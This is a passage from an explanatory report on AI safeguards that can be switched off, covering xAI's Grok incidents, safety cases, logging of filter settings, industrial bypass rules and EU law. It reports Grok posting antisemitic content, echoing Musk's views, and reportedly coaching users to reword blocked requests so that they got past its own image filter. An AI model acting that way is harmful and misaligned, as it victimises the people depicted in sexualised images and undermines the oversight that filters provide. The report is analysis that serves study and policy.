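Sources disagree about whether xAI also blamed the May edit for an answer in which Grok doubted that the Nazis killed six million Jews. *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* reports that it did, while The Decoder reported that xAI hadn't clarified the connection.

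### July 2025: old instructions come back

Less than two months later, Grok called itself "MechaHitler", praised Hitler and repeated antisemitic tropes on X. xAI traced this to an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. The update changed code that runs before the model answers. It mistakenly restored old instructions that xAI no longer intended to use, and these affected how Grok interpreted users' posts.

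The update was live for 16 hours, until about 3 p.m. the next day, before xAI temporarily disabled the chatbot on X. The company then removed the old code, restructured the system and published the new prompt.

Musk offered other explanations. On 9 July he wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". On 12 July, in a post quoted in Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler*, he said he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt, but there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". He hoped a newly trained model would solve it.

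These accounts are compatible but call for different repairs. The old instructions could have made Grok imitate hateful posts, using material it had learned in training. Reverting the code removes the instructions in minutes but leaves in place whatever the model learned, so another badly worded prompt could lead Grok to use that material again.

### Would the May remedies have caught it?

The promised review was meant to stop employees from changing the prompt without authorisation, and xAI didn't describe the July update as unauthorised. Engineers may have reviewed it as ordinary code. A reviewer who looked only at the changed lines could easily have missed the old instructions, because they were already in the system. The reviewer would have found them by checking the assembled prompt, which is the full text that reaches the model.

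Publishing the prompts didn't help either. xAI blamed an instruction that told Grok it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Willison searched the history of the published prompts and didn't find this text, so someone who read every published change that week could not have warned xAI about it.

Monitoring should have caught the problem, because it checks answers regardless of what caused them. The delay was at most 16 hours, since the first offensive reply may have come well after 11 p.m. But praise for Hitler in public posts is relatively easy for a classifier to detect, and xAI had promised that staff would deal with whatever its classifiers missed. Either the monitoring was not yet working properly or nobody on duty could switch the chatbot off quickly.

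xAI could also have released the update to a small share of users first. Engineers often do this with risky software changes, because they can compare the new answers with the old ones before everyone gets them.

None of these measures limits the person in charge. Review stops an employee from acting alone, but if the owner of the company wants a chatbot with weaker safeguards, the change is authorised. Virginia alleges that this happened with Grok's image tools.

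### Quick repairs through the same control

xAI can also correct Grok quickly by editing the prompt. On 15 July 2025, Willison (2025) described two faults in Grok 4, the company's new model. When users asked for its surname, it searched the internet, found the viral "MechaHitler" meme and used that name. When they asked for its opinion, it looked up what xAI or Musk had said and aligned its answer with that.

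xAI changed the prompt, partly by telling Grok to base its responses on independent analysis, and posted the change on GitHub with a commit, a dated record of what was added and removed. This is how the published prompts were supposed to work.

The surname problem also shows that undoing a change doesn't always undo its effects. By then xAI had removed the code behind the July posts, but the posts had become a meme that the next model could find.

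### Spicy mode and the edit button

Grok Imagine, xAI's tool for making and editing pictures and videos, had a preset called "spicy mode". Virginia's attorney general alleges that xAI designed the preset to produce nudity and that Musk personally pressed staff to loosen the tool's restrictions while Grok was trailing its rivals. The state also claims that xAI's safety team had only two or three people before the tool launched. FOX 5 DC's *Virginia sues SpaceX, X and xAI over explicit, child exploitation deepfakes* summarises the complaint.

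Just before Christmas 2025, an "edit image" button appeared that let people alter any picture on X, according to an AFP report in Antena 3's *UE interzice aplicațiile care „dezbracă” oameni*. A stranger could take a photo from somebody's post, have Grok remove the person's clothes and publish the result on X. Many of these requests were short text prompts on X, so turning off spicy mode alone might not have stopped them.

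The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a research and campaign group, estimated that Grok posted about 3 million sexualised images on X between 29 December and 8 January, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. That averages roughly 190 images a minute over the 11 days, with one that appeared to show a child every 41 seconds.

In *Elon Musk's SpaceX just got sued over 3 million Grok AI images*, Tom's Guide rightly calls the figures estimates, not a count of illegal images. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, writes of "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, which is too strong for an estimate. Even if the estimate were several times too high, the number would still be very large.

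### The order of the restrictions

xAI and X didn't withdraw the tools everywhere. They restricted them by user group, feature and country:

| When | Where | Who was affected | Restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early January 2026 | X | Users who don't pay | No generating or editing of images |
| January 2026 | Grok's image editing | Users in places where such images are illegal | No images of real people in revealing clothing |
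| January 2026 | Grok's own app and website | People using the service | No generating or viewing of real people in revealing clothing |
| By October 2026 | Grok's own app and links from it | People with UK network addresses | No viewing, generating or sharing of pornography made with Grok's image tools |
| By October 2026 | Companion chatbots such as Ani | UK users | No sexually explicit conversations |
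| By October 2026 | X | Accounts that haven't passed an age check | No access to content labelled as pornography |

The last four rows come from an October 2026 update by Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, which had pressed the companies for the changes.

The restriction to subscribers limited who could ask for an image, but Grok would still make the same kinds of images. It may have deterred some people, since paying makes a user easier to trace. Virginia points out that X's revenue from purchases in its mobile app rose 18% in one day, while Grok's own app and website still made more graphic images for free.

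A person in Britain can also get around restrictions by country with a VPN, a service that routes traffic through another country so that the user appears to be there. And the UK rules on making pornography don't protect a woman in London if the person editing her photograph is in a country without such rules.

### Did the restrictions hold?

Reuters tested Grok in February 2026, after xAI had announced the January restrictions, and found that it still produced sexualised images of people even when the prompt said they hadn't consented. The restrictions therefore either didn't cover those requests or didn't work reliably.

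Virginia's investigators tested Grok again shortly before the state sued in November. They report that it still turned ordinary photographs of real people into sexualised ones without asking about consent. When it blocked a request, it named the words that had triggered the filter and wrote alternative prompts, one of which produced the image. If this is accurate, the chatbot was helping users get around the filter. xAI could correct this by withholding the triggering words from the model or by instructing it not to help reword blocked requests.

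The state is suing the company, so its account needs independent confirmation. *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026) also notes that the investigators got inconsistent results, which suggests that the filters stopped some requests. A group of state attorneys general accepted in an earlier letter to xAI, described by the Pennsylvania Attorney General, that the first measures appeared to have reduced the volume of such images.

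Blocking new images doesn't remove existing ones. CCDH found that nearly 30% of the images of children it had identified were still publicly accessible on X a week or more later. The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026) adds that many remained available through separate web addresses after they were removed from X.

Virginia also complains about xAI's records. Between September and December 2025, xAI sent more than 135,000 reports of suspected child exploitation to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which passes such reports to US police. The state alleges that more than 90% of them were unusable by police because xAI left out basic information about the user and location until the centre intervened.

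### The argument over permissive modes

Musk defended a permissive mode for adults, writing on 14 January 2026 that Grok should allow "upper body nudity of imaginary adult humans (not real ones)", as R-rated films do, when the adult content setting is on. He wrote that the rules would vary with local law. He also said he knew of no naked images of minors made by Grok, "Literally zero", and that xAI fixes the bug immediately when somebody tricks Grok into doing something unexpected.

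The company took a similar position when Virginia and Oregon sued. It said that sexual content involving minors and nonconsensual explicit images of real people have no place on X or in Grok. It blamed "bad actors" for getting around its safeguards and said it had acted promptly to tighten them.

Critics reply that the weak safeguards were part of the product. Virginia argues that most major AI developers designed their tools to make no sexualised images at all, so as to avoid non-consensual ones, and that xAI chose not to do the same. New Mexico alleges that xAI released Grok despite repeated warnings from employees, testers and users, according to Anews' *Mexico sues Elon Musk, xAI over Grok child sexual abuse material* (2026).

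A mode limited to nude pictures of invented people would be defensible, because an adult who wants such a picture harms nobody. But xAI offered sexual images and the editing of strangers' photographs in the same product, so the filter had to distinguish real people from imaginary ones, and adults from teenagers, in every request. xAI could have kept the permissive mode for pictures generated from scratch and refused all sexual edits of uploaded photographs. This would have stopped some consenting adults from making such edits to pictures of themselves, which seems a minor drawback.

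Musk's denial is also narrower than the complaint against him, because he wrote about naked minors, whereas CCDH counted sexualised images, in which a child may be partly clothed. The claim that users tricked Grok fits poorly with Reuters' test, in which reporters openly told Grok that the person hadn't agreed.

### Where the regulators stand

Malaysia and Indonesia announced temporary bans on Grok in January 2026. Other authorities have acted more slowly, and the main cases were still open in early December.

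Ofcom opened an investigation into X in January. By October it had gathered evidence and was deciding whether X had met its duties to protect people in the UK from illegal content. If it thinks X failed, it will issue a provisional view, and X can respond before the final decision. Ofcom couldn't investigate the creation of illegal images in Grok's own app because of gaps in how the law covers chatbots. It got restrictions there by engaging with xAI, so keeping them in place depends partly on the company's cooperation.

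The European Commission is investigating under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. A separate EU ban on AI tools that undress people in images took effect on 2 December 2026.

In the United States, California's attorney general announced an investigation in January, and the City of Baltimore (2026) sued in March under its consumer protection ordinance. Virginia and Oregon filed the first state lawsuits on 23 November, and New Mexico followed on 1 December. Virginia says the companies declined its request to sign a voluntary compliance agreement before it sued. The allegations in the state lawsuits remain unproven.

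### What a published prompt proves

Anyone can read the prompts that xAI has published, but readers need further evidence that Grok is using them. In the July incident, for example, the instruction that xAI blamed was missing from the published history. Willison called the company's manual process for publishing prompts inadequate and suggested updating GitHub automatically whenever xAI deploys a new prompt.

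Even an up-to-date copy of the prompts would be incomplete. SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, a directory page about the public prompt repository, describes the files as templates. Readers can see the blanks in these templates but not what the code fills them with, and the July fault was in the code. The prompts also don't show the settings of any separate image filters. A user can't tell from one answer what else is affecting the model, as with Anthropic's original hidden limits on Fable 5.

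An outsider can ask Grok to recite its instructions and compare the result with the published text. If many attempts return the same words, that is fairly good evidence that the prompt contains them. It doesn't reliably show that the prompt contains nothing else, because a model can leave things out or follow an instruction to keep them secret.

xAI could attach a fingerprint to each reply, a short code calculated from the template in use. Changing a single letter of the template would change the code, so readers could check it against the published version. But xAI's own servers would calculate the fingerprint, and a dishonest company could attach the wrong one. The best evidence would come from an independent auditor who can inspect the live system and its deployment log, and who arrives without notice.

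Publication still has some value without this. A company can't easily disown text it has posted under its own name. Virginia is now using xAI's prompts against it, citing an instruction to "assume good intent" and another about how to interpret words such as "teenage" and "girl", according to the Associated Press report reproduced in HeadTopics' *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*. Prosecutors would have had much more trouble getting these instructions if xAI had kept them private.

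It is unclear whether xAI still updates the repository to match the running service. xAI listed it on its GitHub page in October 2025, and it was still public in May 2026. Before relying on the files, a researcher can compare the date of the latest commit with known changes in Grok's behaviour. If xAI has announced a new restriction and no file has changed since, either the company made the change somewhere other than the prompt or the repository is out of date.

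## What a safety assessment is worth when the control can be off

Outsiders can't be sure that Grok is using the prompts xAI has published. Anyone who relies on a safety test has a similar problem, because the settings in the test may not be the settings in use. The usual reasoning goes like this:

1. Testers ran the system with its content filter on, and it gave few harmful responses.
2. The system runs with its content filter on.
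3. The system therefore gives few harmful responses in use.

If someone can turn the filter off while the system is running, step 2 may be false. The test result applies only to the assessed configuration, meaning the exact combination of model, instructions and safeguard settings that the testers used.

Step 2 can fail in ordinary ways. A programmer may leave the guardrail out of a call to Bedrock, or set no thresholds for a recent Gemini model, which leaves its adjustable filters off. An Azure customer may have Microsoft's approval to turn off both the filters and the storage of prompts for abuse monitoring. A provider may also change the default, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Terra, so that tests of the old default no longer apply.

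### What a safety case has to establish

Some developers and researchers present this kind of reasoning as a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Whether the filter is on is part of that context, so a safety case for the filtered system doesn't cover the unfiltered one.

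Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, write one for an imaginary company whose AI assistant could help a beginner cause large-scale harm. They divide the argument into small claims and give evidence for each. Two of the claims connect the test with real use:

- The safeguards in the test are a conservative stand-in for those in deployment, so the test doesn't make them look better than they are.
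- The safeguards will stay in place, or improve, for as long as the assistant is available.

To support the claim about the stand-in, the company names the only difference between test and deployment other than account bans, which it tests separately. It repairs weaknesses every 24 hours in deployment, but in the test it also does so after every three successful harmful requests. Experts judge that a beginner gains nothing from more than three answers a day, so the difference shouldn't matter. A company with an adjustable filter would have to give a similar explanation for every possible value of the setting.

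There is much less evidence that the safeguards will stay in place. The company cites its own procedures and judges that nobody outside it is likely to be both motivated and able to remove the safeguards. This may be true of an assistant with fixed safeguards, but customers of a service with a documented off switch can remove one, and a few false alarms before a deadline may motivate them to do so.

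The company would need to know who can turn the filter off, including by leaving a line out of a request, and how much traffic is unfiltered. It would also need test results with the filter off and an alert if the share of unfiltered traffic rises. A provider can collect the test results before it offers the switch. In August 2026, OpenAI took a similar approach to training when it kept its largest planned run on hold while it validated its safeguards and assessed model behaviour on a smaller scale.

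Whether a filter was on is easier to establish than some other claims about deployment. For example, one of the four key claims in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) is that the system won't become significantly less honest after release, which a log of settings could not prove.

### How much longer a safeguard makes an attack take

Clymer and colleagues also model how much a safeguard slows down someone who wants to cause harm. Suppose a beginner needs r harmful answers, could get Q of them a day from an unprotected model, and spends E(r) days in total getting around the safeguards. The work then takes:

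r/Q + E(r) days

For example, suppose someone needs 60 answers from a model and can get three a day, which takes 20 days. If getting around the filter and the model's refusals adds 120 days, the total is 140, and many people would give up. If the filter is off, and getting around the refusals alone adds 10 days, the total is 30. Testers who attacked only the filtered system would have measured the 120-day delay, which doesn't apply to anyone who can use the system unfiltered.

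The model also estimates how long a company has to respond if its safeguards suddenly stop working. In one simulation, Clymer and colleagues assume someone finds a jailbreak that works on every request. With their example numbers, the risk takes three months to pass the acceptable level, so a company that responds within one month acts in time.

Turning a filter back on takes far less than a month, but somebody has to notice that it is off. The imaginary company pays people to keep attacking its protected system to find problems. They might discover a new jailbreak, but their attacks wouldn't reveal that a customer had turned the filter off. The simulation is also based on the assumption that causing harm takes weeks or months of work. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some harms could happen much faster and leave that problem open.

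### The effect of a little unfiltered traffic

Suppose a company finds that 0.01% of responses are harmful with the filter on and 1% with it off, and that 2% of its traffic runs with it off. These numbers are invented. The overall rate is:

0.98 × 0.01% + 0.02 × 1% = 0.0298%

The overall rate of harmful responses is about three times the rate the company measured with the filter on. In a million responses, the 98% that are filtered would include 98 harmful ones and the 2% that are unfiltered would include 200, about two-thirds of the total.

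If the off state is k times as harmful as the on state, and a share q of traffic uses the off state, the overall rate of harm is 1 + q(k − 1) times the rate tested with the filter on. Here k is 100, so turning the filter off for about 1% of traffic doubles the rate.

If the company made its filter ten times as effective, so that only 0.001% of filtered responses were harmful, the overall rate would fall from 0.0298% to about 0.021%. If it kept the old filter and halved the unfiltered traffic to 1%, the rate would fall slightly further, to 0.0199%. A company in this position should find out why people turn the filter off before it spends a year improving the filter.

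The calculation assumes that people who use the off state make the same kinds of requests as everyone else. That is roughly right if they got there by accident, such as by copying sample code without a guardrail. But people who want harmful answers have more reason to look for the off state, so the real effect may be much larger. By contrast, vetted professionals may be less likely than average to misuse it. The table, which again uses invented rates, shows how much it could matter who uses the off state.

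| Who uses the off state | Harmful responses with the filter off | Overall rate | Multiple of the tested rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random sample of users | 1% | 0.0298% | 3 |
| Many people seeking harmful answers | 5% | 0.1098% | 11 |
| Mostly vetted professionals | 0.2% | 0.0138% | 1.4 |

The result also depends on what counts as harmful. A moderator who asks a model to explain a racist insult may get a response that a classifier rates as hateful, though it helps the moderator and hurts nobody. The company should read a sample of the responses produced with the control off before drawing conclusions from their scores. A simple rate of harmful responses also gives an insult the same weight as a working exploit for a hospital's computers.

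### Counting configurations

On Google Cloud, a developer can set each of Gemini's four adjustable categories to one of five explicit thresholds, which gives 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625 combinations. The choice between two scoring methods for the whole request doubles that to 1,250, and the option to turn the jailbreak classifier on or off doubles it again to 2,500. Each new model or system prompt is a reason to repeat the tests.

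Testing 625 combinations separately would take almost 19 million responses. For each combination, testers need a random sample of about 30,000 responses, with none harmful, to be 95% confident that the true rate of harmful responses is below 0.01%.

Testers can avoid most of this work by generating one set of responses with `BLOCK_NONE` and using the saved scores to calculate what each combination would have blocked. Since neither `BLOCK_NONE` nor `OFF` blocks anything, only 256 (4 × 4 × 4 × 4) of the 625 combinations differ in what they block.

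Testers can also start with the state that has the fewest safeguards any user is allowed to reach. Loosening a threshold never makes the filter block more, so turning the filter off for all four categories lets through at least as much harmful text as any other combination of thresholds. If the harmful response rate is acceptable in that state, it is also acceptable under every other combination.

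This shortcut works for single answers but can fail for agents, because a blocked agent may look for another route and do something it wouldn't have done if the filter had let it continue. It also fails for a setting that selects a different model, because neither model is necessarily worse at everything. Testers have to run those cases separately.

If the worst state fails the test, the company still doesn't know how much harm ordinary customers are likely to encounter. It may withdraw an option that moderators need because of a risk that hardly ever arises. Clymer and colleagues warn that overly conservative evaluations can amount to "crying wolf" and burden companies unnecessarily. Testing the most common states and weighting each by its share of traffic gives a more realistic average. But that average becomes outdated when customers change their settings, and it can hide a few people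 doing something very dangerous.

For severe harms, such as help with attacks on critical systems, the company should decide what to allow, and to whom, based on the worst permitted state. For frequent but milder harms, such as insults, the traffic-weighted average is more useful. Testers should always include the default, because that is what a new developer gets.

### Recording what was on

After an incident, an investigator needs to know which safeguards were on when the system produced a particular output. Suppose the law firm's assistant writes a threatening letter at 2:05 p.m. on 3 March. The table shows what the firm should be able to look up, whether or not a law requires it to keep logs.

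| Information | Example | Why the investigator needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Requested value | The program sent none | Distinguishes a decision from an omission |
| Effective value | Violence filter off | Shows what actually applied |
| Scope | Litigation team's project | Identifies other outputs to check |
| Actor | Account that made the change or sent the request | Gives a starting point for finding the person responsible |
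| Approver | Head of litigation | Shows whether someone authorised it |
| Reason | Summarising witness statements | Shows whether the use matched the approval |
| Start and expiry | 1 March to 31 March | Shows whether the approval was still valid |
| Model and filter versions | Exact version of each | Allows a fair attempt to reproduce the result |

The requested value of a setting can differ from the value in effect, for example when an administrator has made a guardrail compulsory on Bedrock, so the firm should save both. The account name doesn't prove who acted, because malware can use an employee's account, as it did in the Nx attack.

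A log of changes records each edit to a setting, and a log of use records which settings applied to each request. If the head of litigation approves an unfiltered guardrail on 1 March and a programmer selects it for 400 requests, the log of changes has one entry and the log of use has 400. Without those 400 entries, nobody can tell whether the threatening letter was one of the unfiltered outputs.

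The log of changes is enough only if every request must use the same setting and each edit takes effect at a known moment. Changes to Daybreak access, for example, take effect after a delay, so even when the exact time of an edit is known, it can be unclear which setting applied to the requests that followed. The log of use is incomplete on its own because it doesn't show who approved the setting or why.

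The firm can connect the two by giving each version of its settings an ID and saving that ID with every request. The investigator can then look up the approval in the change log. A 16-byte ID for each of a million requests takes only 16 megabytes, so storage is not a good reason to leave it out. The firm does not need to keep the text of prompts to do this, although the records still show which employees worked without a filter.

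The people who can turn a safeguard off shouldn't be able to edit the log. The firm can send entries to a separate account that accepts new ones but doesn't allow changes or deletions. Each entry can also include a hash, a short code calculated from the previous entry. If someone changes an old entry, it will no longer match the hash in the next one. Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate all the hashes, so the firm should regularly give the latest one to an outside auditor.

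The filter shouldn't be the only source of these records, because it may record nothing when it is off. The software that reads the setting should write the entry before it decides whether to run the filter.

### How process plants control bypasses

Chemical plants and refineries have long had to manage protections that staff sometimes need to switch off. A safety instrumented system uses sensors, a controller and devices such as valves to stop a process when, for example, the pressure gets too high. Staff may need to bypass it to replace a broken sensor while the plant is running.

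IEC 61511 is an international standard for these systems. In its *Discipline guidance*, the UK's Health and Safety Executive recognises the standard as relevant good practice for the process industry. Elliott's *A bypass by any name is risky. Time for a rethink?* quotes the standard's main rules on bypasses. Elliott works for Schneider Electric, which sells bypass software, but the quoted clauses don't depend on his recommendation of its product.

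Under the standard, designers must minimise the need for bypasses while hazards are present and protect bypasses against unauthorised use, for example with key locks or passwords backed by management controls. A plant may keep running with a safety device bypassed only if a hazard analysis has found that compensating measures reduce the risk enough. Operators must know how long the bypass may last and what to do before removing it. Marszal, in *Kenexis Functional Safety Podcast*, also stresses that a device can't stay in bypass forever.

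Suppose a technician has two hours to replace a pressure sensor. The plant manager approves a bypass of the automatic shutdown, and the control panel shows that the shutdown isn't working. An operator watches another gauge and is ready to close a valve by hand. Before removing the bypass, the technician checks that the new sensor reads correctly.

Norway's offshore safety regulator, Havtil, requires companies to choose compensating measures in advance and apply them as quickly as possible when a safety system is impaired. The measures must be proportionate to the lost protection, and may include reducing activity or shutting down completely. Relevant staff must know the status of every safety system at all times. Havtil's *Management Regulations* also require them to know which individual barriers aren't working.

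The table applies the same ideas to an AI filter.

| Rule | In a process plant | For an AI filter |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | Locks or passwords limit who can bypass a system | Named people can turn the filter off for an approved use |
| Compensating measures | A hazard analysis finds that substitutes are adequate | Someone tests whether human review or another filter catches enough |
| Time limit | Operators know the maximum duration | The setting expires unless someone renews it |
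| Record | Staff can see and track active bypasses | Administrators can see every off state and the requests that used it |
| Restoration | Operators follow set steps before removing the bypass | Someone checks that the filter blocks known harmful examples |

The rules should cover monitoring too. *Bypassing Safety Controls* (2024), from the British trade association BFPA, tells workers to get authorisation before they disable safety equipment, and includes alarms and safety-critical monitoring among the protected controls. By the same reasoning, a company that turns off abuse monitoring needs a substitute even if all its filters stay on. Instrumentation Tools, an engineering site, recommends auditing whether staff use bypasses properly. A manager would then learn if a bypass meant to last two hours had become permanent.

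### Uber's test car

In March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo with automatic emergency braking and a collision warning, but both switched off whenever Uber's driving system took control.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives two technical reasons for switching off the Volvo systems. Their radar used the same frequencies as Uber's, and the brakes weren't designed to choose between competing commands. The Los Angeles Times (2018) reported that the NTSB's preliminary findings also cited a wish to reduce "erratic vehicle behavior" as a reason for not using emergency braking under computer control.

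Euro NCAP, which tests new cars, had found that a Volvo with the same generation of safety technology could avoid a crossing adult at up to 37 mph. That result didn't apply to the Uber car, which had the same kind of equipment but didn't use it in autonomous mode.

Uber's system didn't fully replace the missing protection. It first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian, and it recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. It then delayed its response by one second, partly to avoid braking for false alarms. It was also designed not to brake hard just to make an unavoidable collision less severe.

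The main compensating measure was the person in the driver's seat. Uber had put two people in each car until autumn 2017, when it cut this to one so that it could run more cars. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before impact. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors.

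Uber had reason to know that its operators were an unreliable substitute for automatic braking. It rarely checked the recordings from the cameras inside its cars, but it had still caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018. A proper review of the bypass would have examined whether one unsupervised person could replace automatic braking.

Uber's driving system recorded its detections and decisions in detail, but the Volvo module that records the driver-assistance systems had no data on them because they were off. Volvo therefore had to simulate what its braking would have done. The simulated car avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

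Volvo stood to benefit from a good result and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. The car was also travelling at about the top speed at which the system could respond to pedestrians. But Thatcham Research, a British organisation, recreated the crash with a dummy and found that a standard Volvo either avoided hitting it or slowed considerably. The NTSB concluded that Uber had removed a layer of protection "without replacing their full capabilities".

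Judged by the process-safety rules, Uber's bypass of the Volvo systems was deliberate, but the company had no dedicated safety manager to review it and no formal safety plan. The bypass also had no time limit, since the systems were off whenever the car drove itself and came back on only when a person was driving.

Uber resumed testing nine months later with the Volvo systems active in both modes. It had changed its radar frequency and worked with Volvo to decide which braking command took priority. It also put a second operator back in the car and added a camera that alerts the driver and a supervisor if the driver looks away. The technical conflict was real, but Uber could have solved it, or at least kept the second operator, before testing on public roads.

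### Tesla's driver-monitoring setting

Tesla's Autopilot can steer a car and control its speed, but the driver has to supervise it. The car normally checks this by telling the driver to apply a little force to the steering wheel. In 2023, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US car safety regulator, learned of a setting that let drivers go for extended periods without these prompts. NHTSA (2023) ordered Tesla to answer ten requests for information and documents, including:

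- When the software reached Tesla's engineering cars and its customers' cars, and in which version.
- How many cars had the setting installed, and how many had it enabled.
- How to turn the setting on and how to return the car to normal.
- Why Tesla put the setting in customers' cars, and which customers were eligible.
- What Tesla had learned from using it, and any reports of crashes or near misses with it enabled.

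The most useful part of NHTSA's order to Tesla is the distinction between cars with the software installed and cars with the setting enabled. If a million cars have the software, the current risk is very different when 50 have the setting on than when 500,000 do. But NHTSA didn't ask for a trip-by-trip history, and the number of cars with the setting enabled on one day doesn't show whether a particular car had it enabled during a crash the month before. Tesla would need a log of use to determine that.

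NHTSA also worried that more drivers would try to activate the setting now that the public knew about it. An AI company faces the same problem when it calculates the effect of unfiltered traffic, because a forum post explaining how to turn off a filter can make last month's 2% figure out of date.

Tesla had about a month to respond. A responsible officer had to sign the answers under oath, and the company risked penalties of up to $26,315 a day for failing to respond fully. If it lacked exact information, it had to give an estimate. A company that already keeps the records in the law firm's table could answer most such questions from its files.

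Insurance Journal (2023) notes that the order didn't require a recall. According to Bloomberg News, Tesla replied on time but confidentially, so the public can't learn from its response how many drivers used the setting or how good Tesla's records were. The order is a good model for what a regulator should request, but it doesn't show that companies can supply it.

### Where the comparison with plants and cars fails

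Process plants have few enough bypasses that a manager can approve each one. An AI service may handle millions of requests a day, each with its own settings, so nobody can review every request that turns a safeguard off. A company has to approve categories of use instead, such as summarising court documents in one project, and check samples of requests to see whether people stay within those categories.

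Plant staff usually bypass a safety system to repair something, and they work beside the hazard. Some people who turn off an AI filter want the harmful output and won't be the ones it hurts. The company's hazard analysis therefore has to cover someone who lies on an application or steals an approved account, as well as people who make honest mistakes.

Many legitimate exceptions to AI safeguards are permanent. A moderation team will still need to process threats next year, so forcing it to restore the filter after two hours would be pointless. An expiry date still makes sense if it prompts someone to ask whether the team needs every filter category switched off and whether the same people should have access. The team should be able to keep working while it waits for renewal.

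Compensating measures are also harder to judge for AI. An operator watching a pressure gauge knows what a dangerous reading looks like and has a valve to close. A person reviewing a model's answers may not recognise a subtle flaw in code, and the harm may happen weeks later on a computer the company can't see. The company can test its reviewers by adding known harmful examples to their work, as Anthropic did with its paid testers, before deciding that they can replace a filter.

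Blocking an AI response can cause harm, whereas shutting down a dangerous process often makes a plant safer. The user may be an analyst responding to an attack or a survivor of violence trying to tell her story. A rule that turns every filter back on when an approval expires is therefore safest if the company warns the team beforehand and gives it another way to do urgent work.

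## What the law requires when a safeguard is switched off

Suppose a retailer in Germany buys a tool that ranks job applicants. The vendor built it on a hosted language model and added a content filter that blocks answers mentioning a candidate's health, pregnancy or religion. The filter also blocks answers about former nurses and army chaplains, so the retailer turns it off on the settings page.

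None of the laws covered here has a general rule requiring the retailer to tell a regulator that a safeguard was switched off. The legal consequences depend on what the tool is for, which settings the vendor assessed, what the companies promised and whether anyone was harmed. The binding texts settle some of these points, and the rest is interpretation that courts have yet to test.

### The EU's timetable

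The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, applies in stages. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for high-risk systems because the technical standards were late, and added a ban on certain sexual images.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | The European Commission's powers to enforce the duties of companies that provide general-purpose models |
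| 2 December 2026 | The ban on AI systems that make intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems in listed areas, such as recruitment and education |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems that are part of regulated products |

AKOS, a Slovenian regulator, gives the same last three dates. The retailer's tool is high-risk because it ranks job applicants, but the duties for high-risk systems won't apply for another year.

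They may not apply even then. The Omnibus gives a grace period to types of system already on the market before the deadline, but this ends if their design changes significantly. A vendor that sells the tool with an off switch before December 2027 could argue that using the switch doesn't change the design. The recital on the grace period doesn't mention settings, so this is only a possible reading, but it would favour older tools with adjustable safeguards.

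### When a setting becomes a "substantial modification"

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. A substantial modification makes a new assessment necessary. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) sets out the legal definition, which has two parts:

- The provider didn't foresee or plan the change in the original assessment.
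- The change affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements, or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed it.

The text of this definition is settled, but how it applies to filters is not. The retailer still uses the tool to rank applicants, so its purpose has not changed. Whether switching off the filter affects compliance is less clear, because the filter may have been one of the vendor's measures against discrimination.

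CERRE, a research centre on European regulation, lists reconfigured filters, replaced guardrails and changed safety thresholds among changes that may affect compliance. It proposes the list as material for guidelines that the Commission was still preparing in June 2026. The series in which the list appears received support or input from companies including Microsoft, which sells such filters, though CERRE says the views are the author's alone.

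CERRE's closest example is a retailer that uses the vendor's own settings page to change the scoring weights in a recruitment tool and lower the cut-off for its shortlist. These changes may alter the risks even though the code and training data stay the same. CERRE doesn't decide whether they amount to a substantial modification, because that depends on what the vendor's assessment covered.

The better reading is that the vendor foresaw the change only if it assessed the tool with the filter off. A vendor might argue that building the switch is enough, but then any vendor could avoid a new assessment by adding a switch, however dangerous the tool was with the filter off.

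If a vendor assesses its tool with the filter both on and off, customers can turn the filter off without making a substantial modification, but the vendor has to show that the unfiltered tool meets the requirements. Vendors that assess only the filtered tool avoid that work and leave the legal risk with customers who turn the filter off. Before buying the tool, a retailer should therefore ask which settings the assessment covered.

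When a change requires a new assessment, the EU's Blue Guide, its general guide to product rules, lets companies keep test results for aspects that the change doesn't affect. The retailer might have to repeat the tests for discrimination but not those for cybersecurity.

The definition also works badly for connected systems. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses one AI system to estimate the risk of surgery and a second to monitor patients afterwards. The first vendor recalibrates its system under a plan it declared in advance, so the update is probably not a substantial modification. But the second system sets its alarms from the first system's scores and may now miss patients who are getting worse. A change to a filter that several products share could cause a similar problem without anyone modifying those products.

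The law firm's assistant, which summarises witness statements, probably isn't high-risk, because the Act's category for the administration of justice concerns AI used by or for courts. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* explains that, under the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, a system can't count as high-risk under the Act's list of uses if its intended purpose is outside that list. If the assistant isn't high-risk, the firm could turn off every filter without making a substantial modification in the legal sense.

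### Can the retailer become the provider?

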